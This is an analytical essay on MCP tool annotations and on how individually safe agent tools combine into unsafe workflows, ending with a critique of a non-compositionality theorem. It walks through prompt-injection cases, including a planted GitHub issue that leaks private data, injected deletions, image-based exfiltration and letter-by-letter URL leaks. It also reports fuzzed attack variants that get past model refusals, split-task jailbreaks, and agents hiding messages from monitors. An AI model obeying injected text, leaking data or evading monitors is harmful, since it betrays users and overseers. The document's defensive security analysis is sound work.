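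Trofimov and Novikov studied remote servers instead. Of the 98,291 tools whose definitions they collected, 74% had at least one hint. But one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Both studies suggest that about half of all tools outside a few prolific or well-known sources have no hints.

Accuracy is harder to measure because somebody has to compare the hints with the code, which neither of these studies did. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, picked out tools that looked destructive and had language models classify a sample of them from the source code. About 5% of the destructive tools in this sample lacked their own confirmation step and had a hint marking them as read-only or non-destructive. The estimate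 rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers added destructive tools that their first search had missed. Some of these hints may be defensible, since the study counts sending a message as destructive and human checkers judged a few of the other actions to be reversible. The study can't distinguish lies from mistakes among the rest.

The text of a tool description can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) classifies the ways a description can differ from the tool's code. A tool may do less than described, for example by searching only local files when it should also search the cloud. It may also do something the description omits. In the worst case, a tool described as a file search deletes the file. The model has only the description to go by, and the description gives no reason to avoid the tool.

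### What hosts do with the hints

Accurate hints help only if hosts act on them. Yao and colleagues traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents, and in 39 of them a hint that a tool was destructive made no difference. Some asked for approval before every ordinary call, with or without the hint, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step.

They also tested an attack. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the list contained an injected instruction to delete another, titled "tax records 2025". In one version, the server's only safeguard was a hint marking its delete tool as destructive. Five low-cost models tried to carry out the injected deletion in 180 of 400 runs, and all 180 attempts succeeded. One of the five models never tried. The hint prevented none of the deletions because the four kits that ran the agents ignored it. Stronger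 models might resist the injected instruction more often.

Nuri's account of the clients is more favourable, partly because it includes commercial products and optional modes. Claude can skip the confirmation prompt for read-only tools and always asks about destructive ones, while ChatGPT asks for confirmation unless a tool is marked read-only. Goose, an open-source agent, uses the read-only hint in a mode called Smart Approve, though Yao and colleagues report that it has no approval step by default.

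Server authors mostly leave confirmation to the host. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. One project skips its own confirmation step by default, on the grounds that clients control destructive calls. When Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no human approval by default. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was marked safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the share of pairs with harmless tools that led to an approval prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

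According to the MCP maintainers, people who build autonomous agents tend to see such prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more hints than the protocol has. This difference may be one reason the vocabulary has stayed so small.

### Five questions for a new hint

The maintainers' post of March 2026 proposes five questions for judging any addition to the vocabulary:

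1. What would a client do differently because of it? Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, couldn't see an answer for an early draft of one proposal.
2. Is it useful only if the client trusts the server? A display title is useful either way, but a read-only hint is not.
3. Would a private field do? MCP lets authors attach metadata under names of their own, which may be enough when one company runs both the client and the server.
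4. Does it help a client reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

The fourth question matters most for workflows. A hint that a tool reads private data would help a host notice when a session includes private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A more precise `destructiveHint` would not help the host notice this.

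The fifth question is what happens when the statement is false. If a hint is false, a host makes a worse decision. The maintainers argue that a company that depends on a statement being true needs a contract, and that the contract belongs in the authorisation system, the transport or the software that runs the tools. A contract states what a component guarantees and under which assumptions, and somebody enforces or proves it. Engineers call one common form an assume-guarantee contract.

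Nuri's Kubernetes server can enforce its read-only hints instead of leaving the client to decide whether to respect them. In one configuration it offers 23 tools. With a read-only setting turned on, it offers only the 15 that its developers have marked read-only, and an agent can't call the others.

Even so, the guarantee depends on the agent having no other way to use the server's login credentials. One of the read-only tools returns the server's configuration, including those credentials, so an agent that can also run shell commands could pass them to another program and change the cluster anyway. This could happen even though the tool's hint is accurate, since reading a configuration changes nothing, and the server enforces its setting correctly. Nuri recommends leaving that tool out and giving the server an account with only the permissions the agent needs, so that the cluster rejects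 any other change.

### Proposals on sensitivity, trust and preflight checks

Several proposals would extend the hints. The most relevant to the salary example is Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), which people at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at work. It would label the results of calls as well as tool definitions. That matters for `read_file`, whose output may be confidential or harmless depending on the file. The current MCP specification lets a result include metadata about its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not about its sensitivity.

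An early summary of SEP-1913 lists labels for sensitive data, private data, open-world content and malicious activity, with rules for keeping the sensitivity labels as the agent continues its work. Sample code by Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811), in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, is more detailed, with fields for kinds of sensitive data, such as financial records and credentials, and for where a tool's inputs and outputs go.

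With such labels, the file server could mark the salary spreadsheet as sensitive in the result of call 1. The host would keep the mark through call 3, even though the model had rewritten the text, and could warn the user before call 4. But the file server would need a record that the spreadsheet was confidential, and an ordinary file server has only its name and contents. The labels would also still be hints. A missing warning from an untrusted server could allow the leak, though a false one would cause little more than an unnecessary prompt. Researchers have proposed manifests, which are policy files about how tools handle data, partly so that a host can enforce such restrictions itself.

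The other main proposal, *SEP-1862* by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), deals with tools that do several things. A tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete has to be marked destructive for every call, because its hints must cover the worst case. Under the proposal, the client would send the tool's name and intended arguments in a preflight `tools/resolve` request before the call. The server would return a definition for that use, with a read marked read-only and a deletion marked destructive.

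For `send_email`, a preflight check could distinguish a message to three colleagues from one to a list with outside members. But if the client included the body of the email in the check, the server would receive the salary summary before the user had approved anything. The client could avoid this by sending only the recipients, provided the server accepted an incomplete set of arguments. A dishonest server could also lie in its answer to the check as easily as in the original definition.

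None of these proposals has become part of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol charter for a Tool Annotations Interest Group, dated 20 April 2026, listed SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 as drafts, along with a broader set of annotations for governance and a proposal on model preferences. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. Nuri found in October that SEP-1913 was still a draft and that no proposal for new hints had been accepted. In late November, the protocol's index of proposals still listed none of them as accepted or final. The group's page then still listed as an open question whether the protocol should have annotations on results, or annotations that change from one call to the next.

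### OWL-S, an earlier and richer attempt

Researchers had tried a far more expressive approach two decades earlier. OWL-S was a language for describing web services in enough detail that software could find, combine and run them without a programmer. Its designers built it on OWL, a logical language for defining concepts and the relations between them. In November 2004 they submitted it to the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many web standards.

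An OWL-S author could describe a service's inputs and outputs, as in MCP, but also its preconditions and effects. A precondition must be true before the service runs, and an effect is a change the service makes in the world. An online bookshop might have a valid credit card as its precondition and a receipt as its output. The effects would be that the shop charges the card and the customer owns the book. Effects could depend on conditions, so the author could add that an overdrawn card leads to an error message and no sale. The language could also describe whole workflows, with sequences, branches, loops and parallel steps.

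A planning program could then search for a series of services in which earlier steps established the preconditions of later ones. Researchers at the University of Maryland did this by translating OWL-S descriptions into the input format of the SHOP2 planner.

In principle, OWL-S could have expressed the rule violated by the salary workflow. The description of `send_email` could have included the precondition that every recipient is allowed to see everything in the message. To apply that to the summary, a planner would also need a statement that the output of `summarize` is as confidential as its most confidential input. All four tool descriptions would have to use the same definition of "confidential", and somebody would have to label the spreadsheet.

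That amount of shared work is probably the main reason OWL-S saw little use outside research. Writing a description in formal logic was laborious, and the description was useful only if many other people described their services with the same concepts. Most companies already knew which services they wanted, so a programmer could read the documentation and write the connection by hand. OWL-S was also designed to work with WSDL, an XML format for describing web services, and many developers moved to simpler web interfaces that didn't use WSDL. In 2007 the consortium standardised a much simpler method, SAWSDL, which adds links from a service's description to concepts defined elsewhere and has no language of its own for preconditions or effects.

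Language models have made part of this easier, because they can use a tool after reading a sentence of ordinary prose and could probably draft preconditions and effects for a person to correct. But OWL-S had no way to check that a service's code had the effects in its description, so a planner that relied on a false effect would go wrong in the same way as a host that relied on a false `readOnlyHint`.

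## How harmless tools combine into harmful workflows

A company that approves tools one at a time assumes that a workflow is safe if every tool in it is safe. This is true only if four conditions hold. A tool that is safe with one set of data must be safe with any other. The user must want every call they have authorised. Tools must not disrupt the conditions that made other tools safe. Finally, some person or program must see enough of a task to notice that it is harmful. Any of these conditions can fail, and the results are quite different depending on which one does.

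### A secret that moves with a file

Tools can leak a secret even when there is no attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. The user then asks it to publish the whole repository, the folder that holds the project's files and their history, on GitHub. The configuration file contains a private API key, which works like a password between programs. One tool copies the key into the new repository and another publishes it. The Brown University researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model. A stronger model might notice the key, but nothing in either tool would make it check for one.

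The user asked for both steps, so a permission check on either call would have passed. Copying the file only put the key in another private folder, and publishing repositories is a normal use of a Git tool. The premise that a tool's safety doesn't depend on its data fails here, because the copy made the repository unsafe to publish.

In the salary example, the model read the confidential figures and rewrote them. Here it may never have read the key, because a tool can copy a file without putting its contents into the model's context. A host that inspected only the model's input and output could therefore miss the leak.

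Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed rule for all tasks could prevent this only by banning something broad, such as all network access, and that users would soon turn it off. A narrower check is possible for some secrets. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan MCP tool calls involving public repositories for exposed credentials. Such a scan has a good chance of finding an API key, since many have a recognisable format, but little chance of finding a customer list or an unannounced price, which look like any other text.

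### Outside text and the user's authority

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler working as designed destroyed billing records in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file entered its name, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the records.

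Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler gained its second permission. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reasons to write there. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

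Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Operating-system designers call these references capabilities, using the word more narrowly than usual. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a reference to that file, and the user didn't have one.

An agent that reads outside content can become a confused deputy too. Its tools run with the user's login, but strangers write some of the text that influences its next call. Tymshare's programmers could have specified which authority the compiler should use for each file, but a language model doesn't firmly separate its user's instructions from a stranger's text.

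An attacker can steal data through an agent that has the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that people can easily combine the three. An email reader supplies the first two, because an inbox is private and anybody can write to it. Any tool that makes web requests supplies the third, and so can a link that the user clicks. Vendors usually fix such holes in their own products by blocking the way to send data out. But Willison argues that they can't protect a user who mixes tools from several sources, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes easy. MCP's maintainers describe one such mixture, in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

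Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration, an attack that needed only one server and targeted repositories the company had set up for the purpose. A user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server with an account that owned one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a publicly readable pull request (a proposed change to the code). The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

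GitHub's server correctly allowed an account to read and write to its own repositories. But a call within the user's authority is not always one the user wants. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the fault was in how the agent used it. Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call by default, but many users had switched to "Always Allow".

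The company suggests restricting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from carrying a bug fix from one repository to another. GitHub's later scan for credentials would probably have missed the leak, because salary information doesn't resemble a credential.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that lacks one of the three capabilities can still do harm. The configuration file leaked without any untrusted content. An agent can also follow an injected instruction to delete the user's notes even if it has no way to send data out. A host that checks only for the three capabilities together would miss both cases.

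Researchers have continued to find similar weaknesses in 2026, though most of the cases collected in Willison (2026), *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, are demonstrations with no known victims. In January, the security company PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could leak files even though it limited outgoing traffic to approved domains. Approving a domain is safe only if attackers can't collect data from it, and the approved list included Anthropic's own API, where an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account.

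Models and their safeguards also appear to have improved a great deal. In August, Anthropic published the results of a test in which Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic also gave each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command to approve or refuse. Only 13.6% refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

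Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking test instructions have the agent install a malicious package. Even if all 720 attempts in the test had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and they weren't fully independent because they reused 72 scenarios. The result is still much better than the record of 2025, but it is little evidence about the copied configuration file, where the agent had no hostile instruction to resist.

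### Correct functions that interfere

Telephone engineers had a similar problem with features that worked separately but conflicted when combined. Call waiting alerts a customer to a second call, and call forwarding can send a call to another number when the line is busy. If a customer has both and a second call arrives during the first, the system can either alert the customer or forward the call, and neither is obviously right. In some designs, the outcome depends on which feature reacts first. Engineers use the term "feature interaction" for cases where one feature changes how another behaves.

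Some interactions between phone features defeat a rule that a customer has set. Suppose a parent blocks outgoing calls to a certain number. A child dials a friend, whose phone forwards the call to the blocked number. The block correctly allows the friend's number and the forwarding correctly passes the call on, yet the child reaches the number the parent wanted to block. In the mid-1990s, engineers knew of interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs of eight ordinary features, including three-way calling and emergency calls.

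Banning all interactions would be a mistake, though, because some are helpful. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* stresses this, and adds that the boundary between good and bad interactions is often subjective. This applies even more to agents, since people connect a calendar to an email tool so that one will affect the other. *Feature interaction*, by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, divides the telephone research into better software engineering, formal methods, and techniques that work while the network is running. With any of these, someone still has to decide which interactions are acceptable.

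Doshi and colleagues apply the idea to agents, and their calendar agent is a good example. Its rules on notifying attendees conflict with its privacy rules only when a private appointment displaces a shared meeting.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a less obvious interaction, which Willison reported in May 2026. Three features were involved:

| Feature | Why it seems harmless | What it contributed |
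|---|---|---|
| The agent can email the user's own inbox without approval | The user is the only recipient | A way to place content in front of the user |
| Messages can display images from outside websites | Many mail programs do this | A network request when the user opens the message |
| OneDrive can create download links that work without a login | People use them to share files | Access to the file for anyone with the link |

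A successful prompt injection could combine them so that opening the message sent the download links to an attacker. Messages to the user's own inbox were exempt from approval because they were assumed to stay there, and the image feature made that assumption false. The mistake was to expect each tool to keep operating under the conditions in which someone judged it safe. The agent was also a confused deputy, because the attack began with an injected instruction. But blocking outside images would close this route even if the agent still obeyed the attacker.

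Timing can cause interference even without an attacker or secret data. Suppose the calendar agent lists the day's events, finds three o'clock free and decides to move a meeting there. Before it does, a colleague books that slot. The agent then moves the meeting into a new conflict and emails everyone about it. The list was accurate when the agent read it, and the update did what the agent requested. Databases can prevent this by rejecting an update if the record has changed since the program read it. A host cannot tell from MCP's four hints whether a tool makes such a check.

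### Work divided between agents

An agent may refuse a harmful task if it can see the whole task, but if someone splits the task among several agents, each may see only a harmless piece. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in systems of interacting agents "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

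In a 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get two language models to write code with a security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused harmful requests, while a less capable model, Llama 2 70B with its safeguards disabled, complied with them. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude the difficult programming as an innocent task and gave Llama the objectionable part, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

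A group of models can do what each member would refuse or be unable to do. It is debatable whether both models were safe to begin with, since Llama was harmless only because it lacked skill. Both models are also old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the method needs only one capable model that will do harmless subtasks, and a model that refused all of them would be useless.

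Small, unintended errors can also add up across a workflow. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered the same factual questions using the new text. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking only that step might accept. In a chain of eight agents, each agent's work could pass such a check even though the final text misled readers.

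Confidential data can leak in the same gradual way when an agent with access to sensitive records passes a summary to an agent with fewer permissions. If the agents all use one employee's login, as many do, the logs may not show which agent passed the information on.

One response is to have a monitor read every message between the agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because models can hide messages in their choice of ordinary words, and some methods are statistically undetectable in theory. Paraphrasing every message should disrupt the hidden ones, but it also disrupts legitimate work. In 50 attempts by a team of agents to write small programs, 15 fully succeeded without paraphrasing, 4 with simple paraphrasing, and 3 with paraphrasing that took account of the context. Some capacity for hidden messages remained with both kinds of paraphrasing.

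The paper is explicitly an attempt to anticipate threats that people have not yet widely observed. Its evidence that agents could collude in secret is much stronger than any evidence that deployed agents do. The split tasks and leaking summaries seem a more immediate concern because they require no secret communication.

### ChainFuzzer's search for dangerous chains

The cases so far show that harmful combinations exist, but not how common they are. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain, with 998 tools altogether. It used fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs and watching for failures.

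The ChainFuzzer paper opens with the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer looks for such chains in three stages.

ChainFuzzer builds chains backwards, starting with the last tool. It searches the tools' source code for five kinds of risky operation: running a system command, executing code, making a network request, querying a database and rendering a template. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can influence the operation, which left 199 tools. Working back from these sinks, ChainFuzzer links two tools if the later one can use part of the earlier one's output or read something the earlier one saved. A language model, GPT-4o, discards chains that make no sense as a task. This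 process produced 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that every link was genuine in 183.

Next, ChainFuzzer has to make the agent follow each chain. It writes a request, records which tools the agent calls, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. On the sample of 200 chains, these revisions raised the share of runs that followed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. ChainFuzzer found a stable request for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

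In the last stage, ChainFuzzer inserts a test attack, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, and checks whether the attack reaches the risky operation. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries altered versions. The agents ran GPT-5.1, which blocked many of the first attempts. In 500 trials on already confirmed vulnerabilities, the original attacks worked 18% of the time and the altered ones 89%. An application that relied on the model to refuse would have had rather weak protection.

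| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Needing several tools | 302 |
| Needing one tool | 63 |
| Triggered by a malicious user's request | 225 |
| Triggered by outside content | 140 |
| Applications affected | 19 of 20 |

Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) involved combinations of tools, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. Most of the attacks came from a malicious user of the agent, such as a customer attacking a company's hosted assistant. Another 38% arrived through outside content, as in the GitHub case.

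These numbers don't measure how often agents go wrong in normal use, because ChainFuzzer writes requests that steer the agent along a chosen chain. That is realistic if the user is the attacker, but if the attack is in a web page, an innocent user would also have to ask for something that sets off the right chain. The standard of proof also varies. For system commands, which account for 121 of the 365 vulnerabilities, a test succeeds once the attack influences the arguments of the risky operation. Tests of executed code also require evidence of an effect.

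ChainFuzzer also limited its search to tools that can do something technically risky. It doesn't test whether confidential data has reached the wrong people, so it might not count either the salary email or the published API key as a vulnerability. Its results therefore mostly concern outside text and malicious users, and provide little evidence about accidental leaks.

Fuzzing also can't prove that an application is safe. ChainFuzzer confirmed no vulnerabilities in one of the 20 applications, but that application may have some of another kind or in a chain that the search missed. The researchers checked how many of the extracted chains were genuine but didn't measure how many genuine chains the program had missed. ChainFuzzer found no stable request for another 175 candidate chains, though an agent might still follow one of them occasionally. Wu and colleagues add that results depend on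 network settings, permissions and available credentials, so a chain that fails in the laboratory may work at a customer's site.

### The number of combinations to test

An alternative is to test every combination, but this means testing more than each set of tools once. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three. For 15 tools, that gives 105 pairs and 455 triples, which a team could review with enough time. Each set produces several cases, though, because order matters, agents can call a tool twice, and the same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments. The last row of the table assumes only two relevant kinds of argument per tool, such as a recipient inside or outside the company.

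| What counts as a different case, for 15 tools | Two calls | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Different tools, in any order | 105 | 455 |
| Different tools, in a particular order | 210 | 2,730 |
| The same tool may appear more than once | 225 | 3,375 |
| Each call has one of two kinds of argument | 900 | 27,000 |

ChainFuzzer took 68 hours for its 2,388 chains, or about 1.7 minutes each. At that pace, 27,000 cases would take about a month of continuous running. That is expensive but possible, and a company could split the work across many machines. But the number of cases grows quickly with both the length of the workflow and the number of tools. The average application in the study had about 50 tools, which gives 117,600 ordered sequences of three different tools and over 5.5 million of four. ChainFuzzer reduced this to about 119 chains per application by considering only those that end in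 a risky operation. Any such shortcut requires knowing in advance which endings are harmful.

The team also has to keep testing after the first round. A sixteenth tool adds 15 new pairs and 105 new triples. If one of the original 15 tools changes, the team has to retest 14 pairs and 91 triples.

Testing only pairs would save most of this work, but it would miss the lethal trifecta when the three capabilities come from three different tools. Any two of those tools might pass, a possibility formalized in a model of combined capabilities. Long workflows can also cause harm that doesn't appear in the first few steps, such as the gradual loss of accuracy over eight rewrites.

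Even a review of every pair and triple of different tools could miss a leak that comes from using one tool repeatedly. Anthropic had restricted which pages Claude's web-fetching tool could open, to keep data from leaking through web addresses, but the tool could still follow links on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Ayush Paul built a site whose links let the agent spell out information about the user one letter at a time. According to Willison, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

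## When two safe sets of capabilities are unsafe together

Nobody can test every combination of tools, so it would help to calculate which ones are dangerous. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proposes a way to do this that ignores individual tool calls and considers only what an agent, or a group of agents, could eventually do. The paper's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but unsafe together. The theorem is correct and takes only a few lines to prove, but several claims Spera builds around it are false.

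### Rules and closure

A capability here is anything an agent can do or obtain, such as reading payroll data or booking a flight. A rule gives an agent new capabilities once it has all the capabilities the rule requires. The rules form a directed hypergraph, in which each rule is an edge that can connect more than two capabilities, whereas an edge in an ordinary graph connects only two points. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the agent has after applying the rules until nothing new appears. Someone must also choose a forbidden set of capabilities that no agent should reach. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

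Spera's main example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It has 12 capabilities and eight rules:

| Rule | Preconditions | What they yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding the request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | User profile, flight search, hotel search | Price optimisation |
| 3 | Price optimisation, visa check | Flight booking |
| 4 | Price optimisation | Hotel booking |
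| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 6 | Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| 7 | Hotel booking | Local recommendations |
| 8 | Flight booking, hotel booking, travel insurance | Bundle discount |

The algorithm computes a closure by counting the preconditions still missing for each rule. Suppose the assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and the user profile. Understanding the request brings the count for rule 1 to zero, which adds both searches and the visa check. The user profile lowers the count for rule 2 from three to two, and the two searches bring it to zero, which adds price optimisation. Price optimisation completes rules 3 and 4, which add the two bookings. The bookings complete rules 5, 6 and 7, and the travel insurance from rule 6 completes rule 8. The assistant then has all 12 capabilities.

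The algorithm processes each capability once and lowers each counter at most once per precondition, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. An ordinary computer could handle thousands of rules almost instantly.

An assistant that starts with only the ability to understand requests reaches four capabilities but no more, because rule 2 requires the user profile. One that starts with only the user profile gains nothing. Suppose a company forbids its assistants to book flights. Each of these two assistants is safe, but an assistant that starts with both capabilities is unsafe because it can book flights.

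### The theorem with three capabilities

Spera's proof uses the smallest case in which this can happen. It has three capabilities and one rule, under which the first two together yield the third. In the salary example, the first two could be reading payroll data and emailing outsiders, and the third could be disclosing payroll data, which is forbidden.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
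|---|---|---|
| Reading payroll data | Reading payroll data | Yes |
| Emailing outsiders | Emailing outsiders | Yes |
| Both | Both, plus disclosure of payroll data | No |

This table is the whole proof. Two capabilities would not be enough. If one of them is forbidden, a safe set can contain at most the other, so combining safe sets always gives another safe set.

The problem also can't arise if every rule has a single precondition. Each capability in the closure of two combined sets is then either a starting capability or can be traced back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. That starting capability belongs to one of the two sets, so that set could have reached the same result alone. In symbols, cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*). If neither closure on the right contains anything forbidden, the one on the left doesn't either. Spera states this equation only for closures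 that have nothing in common, but it also holds when they overlap.

The theorem shows that a company can't approve components just because each is safe alone. A stricter check on single components would work, though, so Spera goes too far in concluding that better component design cannot fix the problem. The company could choose one large safe set of capabilities and approve only components whose capabilities all belong to it. Any group of approved components would then stay inside the safe set. In the payroll example, this would mean banning either every component that reads payroll data or every component that emails outsiders. Many companies would find such a check too restrictive.

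### Minimal unsafe sets and groups of agents

A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. With flight booking forbidden, the Paris example has five such sets:

- flight booking itself
- understanding the request and the user profile
- understanding the request and price optimisation
- price optimisation and the visa check
- the user profile, flight search, hotel search and the visa check

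Willison's lethal trifecta would be a minimal unsafe set of three capabilities.

Spera uses these sets to test a group of agents. The group is unsafe exactly when its agents' pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so a pool that contains an unsafe set is itself unsafe. Conversely, if a pool is unsafe, capabilities can be removed one at a time as long as the rest remains unsafe. This process has to stop, and the set that remains is minimally unsafe.

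It is important to test the whole pool, because testing agents in pairs can miss the trifecta just as testing tools in pairs can.

Spera recommends computing the minimal unsafe sets once and checking each new group against the list, and argues that this makes the method practical. But computing a single closure of the pooled capabilities gives the same answer without a list, and is already fast. The list is more useful for making an unsafe group safe. This requires removing at least one capability from every minimal unsafe set in the pool, and the list shows which removals would work.

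### Diminishing returns

Spera also claims that the size of a closure has diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to the closure of a large set than to the closure of a smaller set inside it. The three-capability example contradicts this. Reading payroll data and emailing outsiders each have a closure of one capability on their own, but together they have a closure of three. Emailing outsiders therefore adds one capability when the starting set is empty, but two when the set already contains reading payroll data. In the Paris example, the user profile adds one capability by itself and eight to an assistant that can already understand requests.

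The claim of diminishing returns fails in every system where two safe sets can be unsafe together. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two closures that together yield a capability neither contains. Diminishing returns would limit the closure of their union to |*X*| + |*Y*| − |*X* ∩ *Y*| elements, which is the number of capabilities in the union, but the closure has at least one more. Spera's proof treats closure size as if it were a rank function, a measure from another branch of mathematics. Rank functions do have diminishing returns.

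The error matters because Spera uses it to derive a guarantee for a greedy method of acquiring capabilities, which repeatedly adds whichever one enlarges the closure most. With diminishing returns, this method would always achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Without them, it can do far worse. Suppose an agent may acquire two of four capabilities. A and B yield 98 others together but nothing separately, while C and D each yield one other. The greedy method picks C and D and ends with four capabilities, when A and B would have given it 100.

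In the abstract, Spera claims the same 63% guarantee for a greedy defence against attackers who add rules to a system, but later in the paper lists practical defences with such guarantees as an open problem.

### How hard the calculations are

A fast method can decide whether a given set of capabilities is minimally unsafe. It computes the closure of the set and checks that it contains something forbidden. It then leaves out each capability in turn and checks that the closure of the rest contains nothing forbidden. Larger removals need no check because every subset of a safe set is safe, so a set of *k* capabilities takes *k* + 1 closures. According to Spera, this problem is coNP-complete, but if it were, the method would prove that P equals NP, which nobody has done.

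Spera's hardness proof starts from the related problem of checking whether a set contains a member of every group in a collection, and whether removing any single element would leave some group without one. The paper treats that problem as coNP-complete too, but testing the removal of each element in turn solves it just as quickly.

The number of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous. Suppose a harmful process has 20 stages, and either of two tools can complete each stage. Each minimal unsafe set contains one tool per stage, so the 40 tools form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sets. Even an efficient program must write out every one to list them all. Spera suggests that the list is manageable if rules have few preconditions, but this example needs only two per rule. One rule can combine the first two stages, another can add the third, and so on.

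Spera also wrongly argues that deciding whether any capability emerges from a joint rule is P-complete, which would probably make it impossible to speed up much by dividing the work among many processors. If anything emerges, some joint rule must be the first to apply, and the agent must be able to reach all of that rule's preconditions through rules with a single precondition. Finding such a rule only requires tracing paths through an ordinary graph, which many processors can share efficiently. The separate problem of deciding whether an agent can reach one particular capability is P-complete.

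None of these mistakes affects the central theorem or the closure algorithm. Correcting them mostly helps in practice, because the checks are easier than Spera thought.

### The safe audit surface

Spera's main practical proposal, a report called the "safe audit surface", contains an error that could mislead somebody who used it. The report describes what an agent could safely acquire next, and part of it ranks possible additions by how many new permitted capabilities each would bring.

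If a Paris assistant can only understand requests and its company forbids flight booking, the highest-ranked additions are the user profile, which brings seven permitted capabilities, and price optimisation, which brings six. Both also lead to flight booking. The formula leaves forbidden capabilities out of the count but doesn't exclude additions that lead to them.

The report can also omit safe additions. Spera claims that every safe first step supplies the last missing precondition of some rule, but giving this assistant travel insurance is safe and completes no rule. That addition would appear in the report only if the ranking were long enough. Both problems are easy to fix by computing the closure for each possible addition and listing every addition that reaches nothing forbidden.

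### How new the theorem is

Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof, to the best of the author's knowledge, that safety is non-compositional when capabilities have joint preconditions. In the section on related work, however, Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematical observation is not new. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, if-then statements that logicians had studied for decades. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski published the relevant theory of their closures in 1976, and Giorgio Gallo and colleagues laid the foundations for reachability in directed hypergraphs in 1993. Security researchers had long studied attackers who combine permissions to gain greater ones, and had shown that confidentiality can fail when two systems that each protect it are connected.

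Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to agents, which seems useful because many companies still approve tools separately. The proof is so short that the mathematics can hardly be new.

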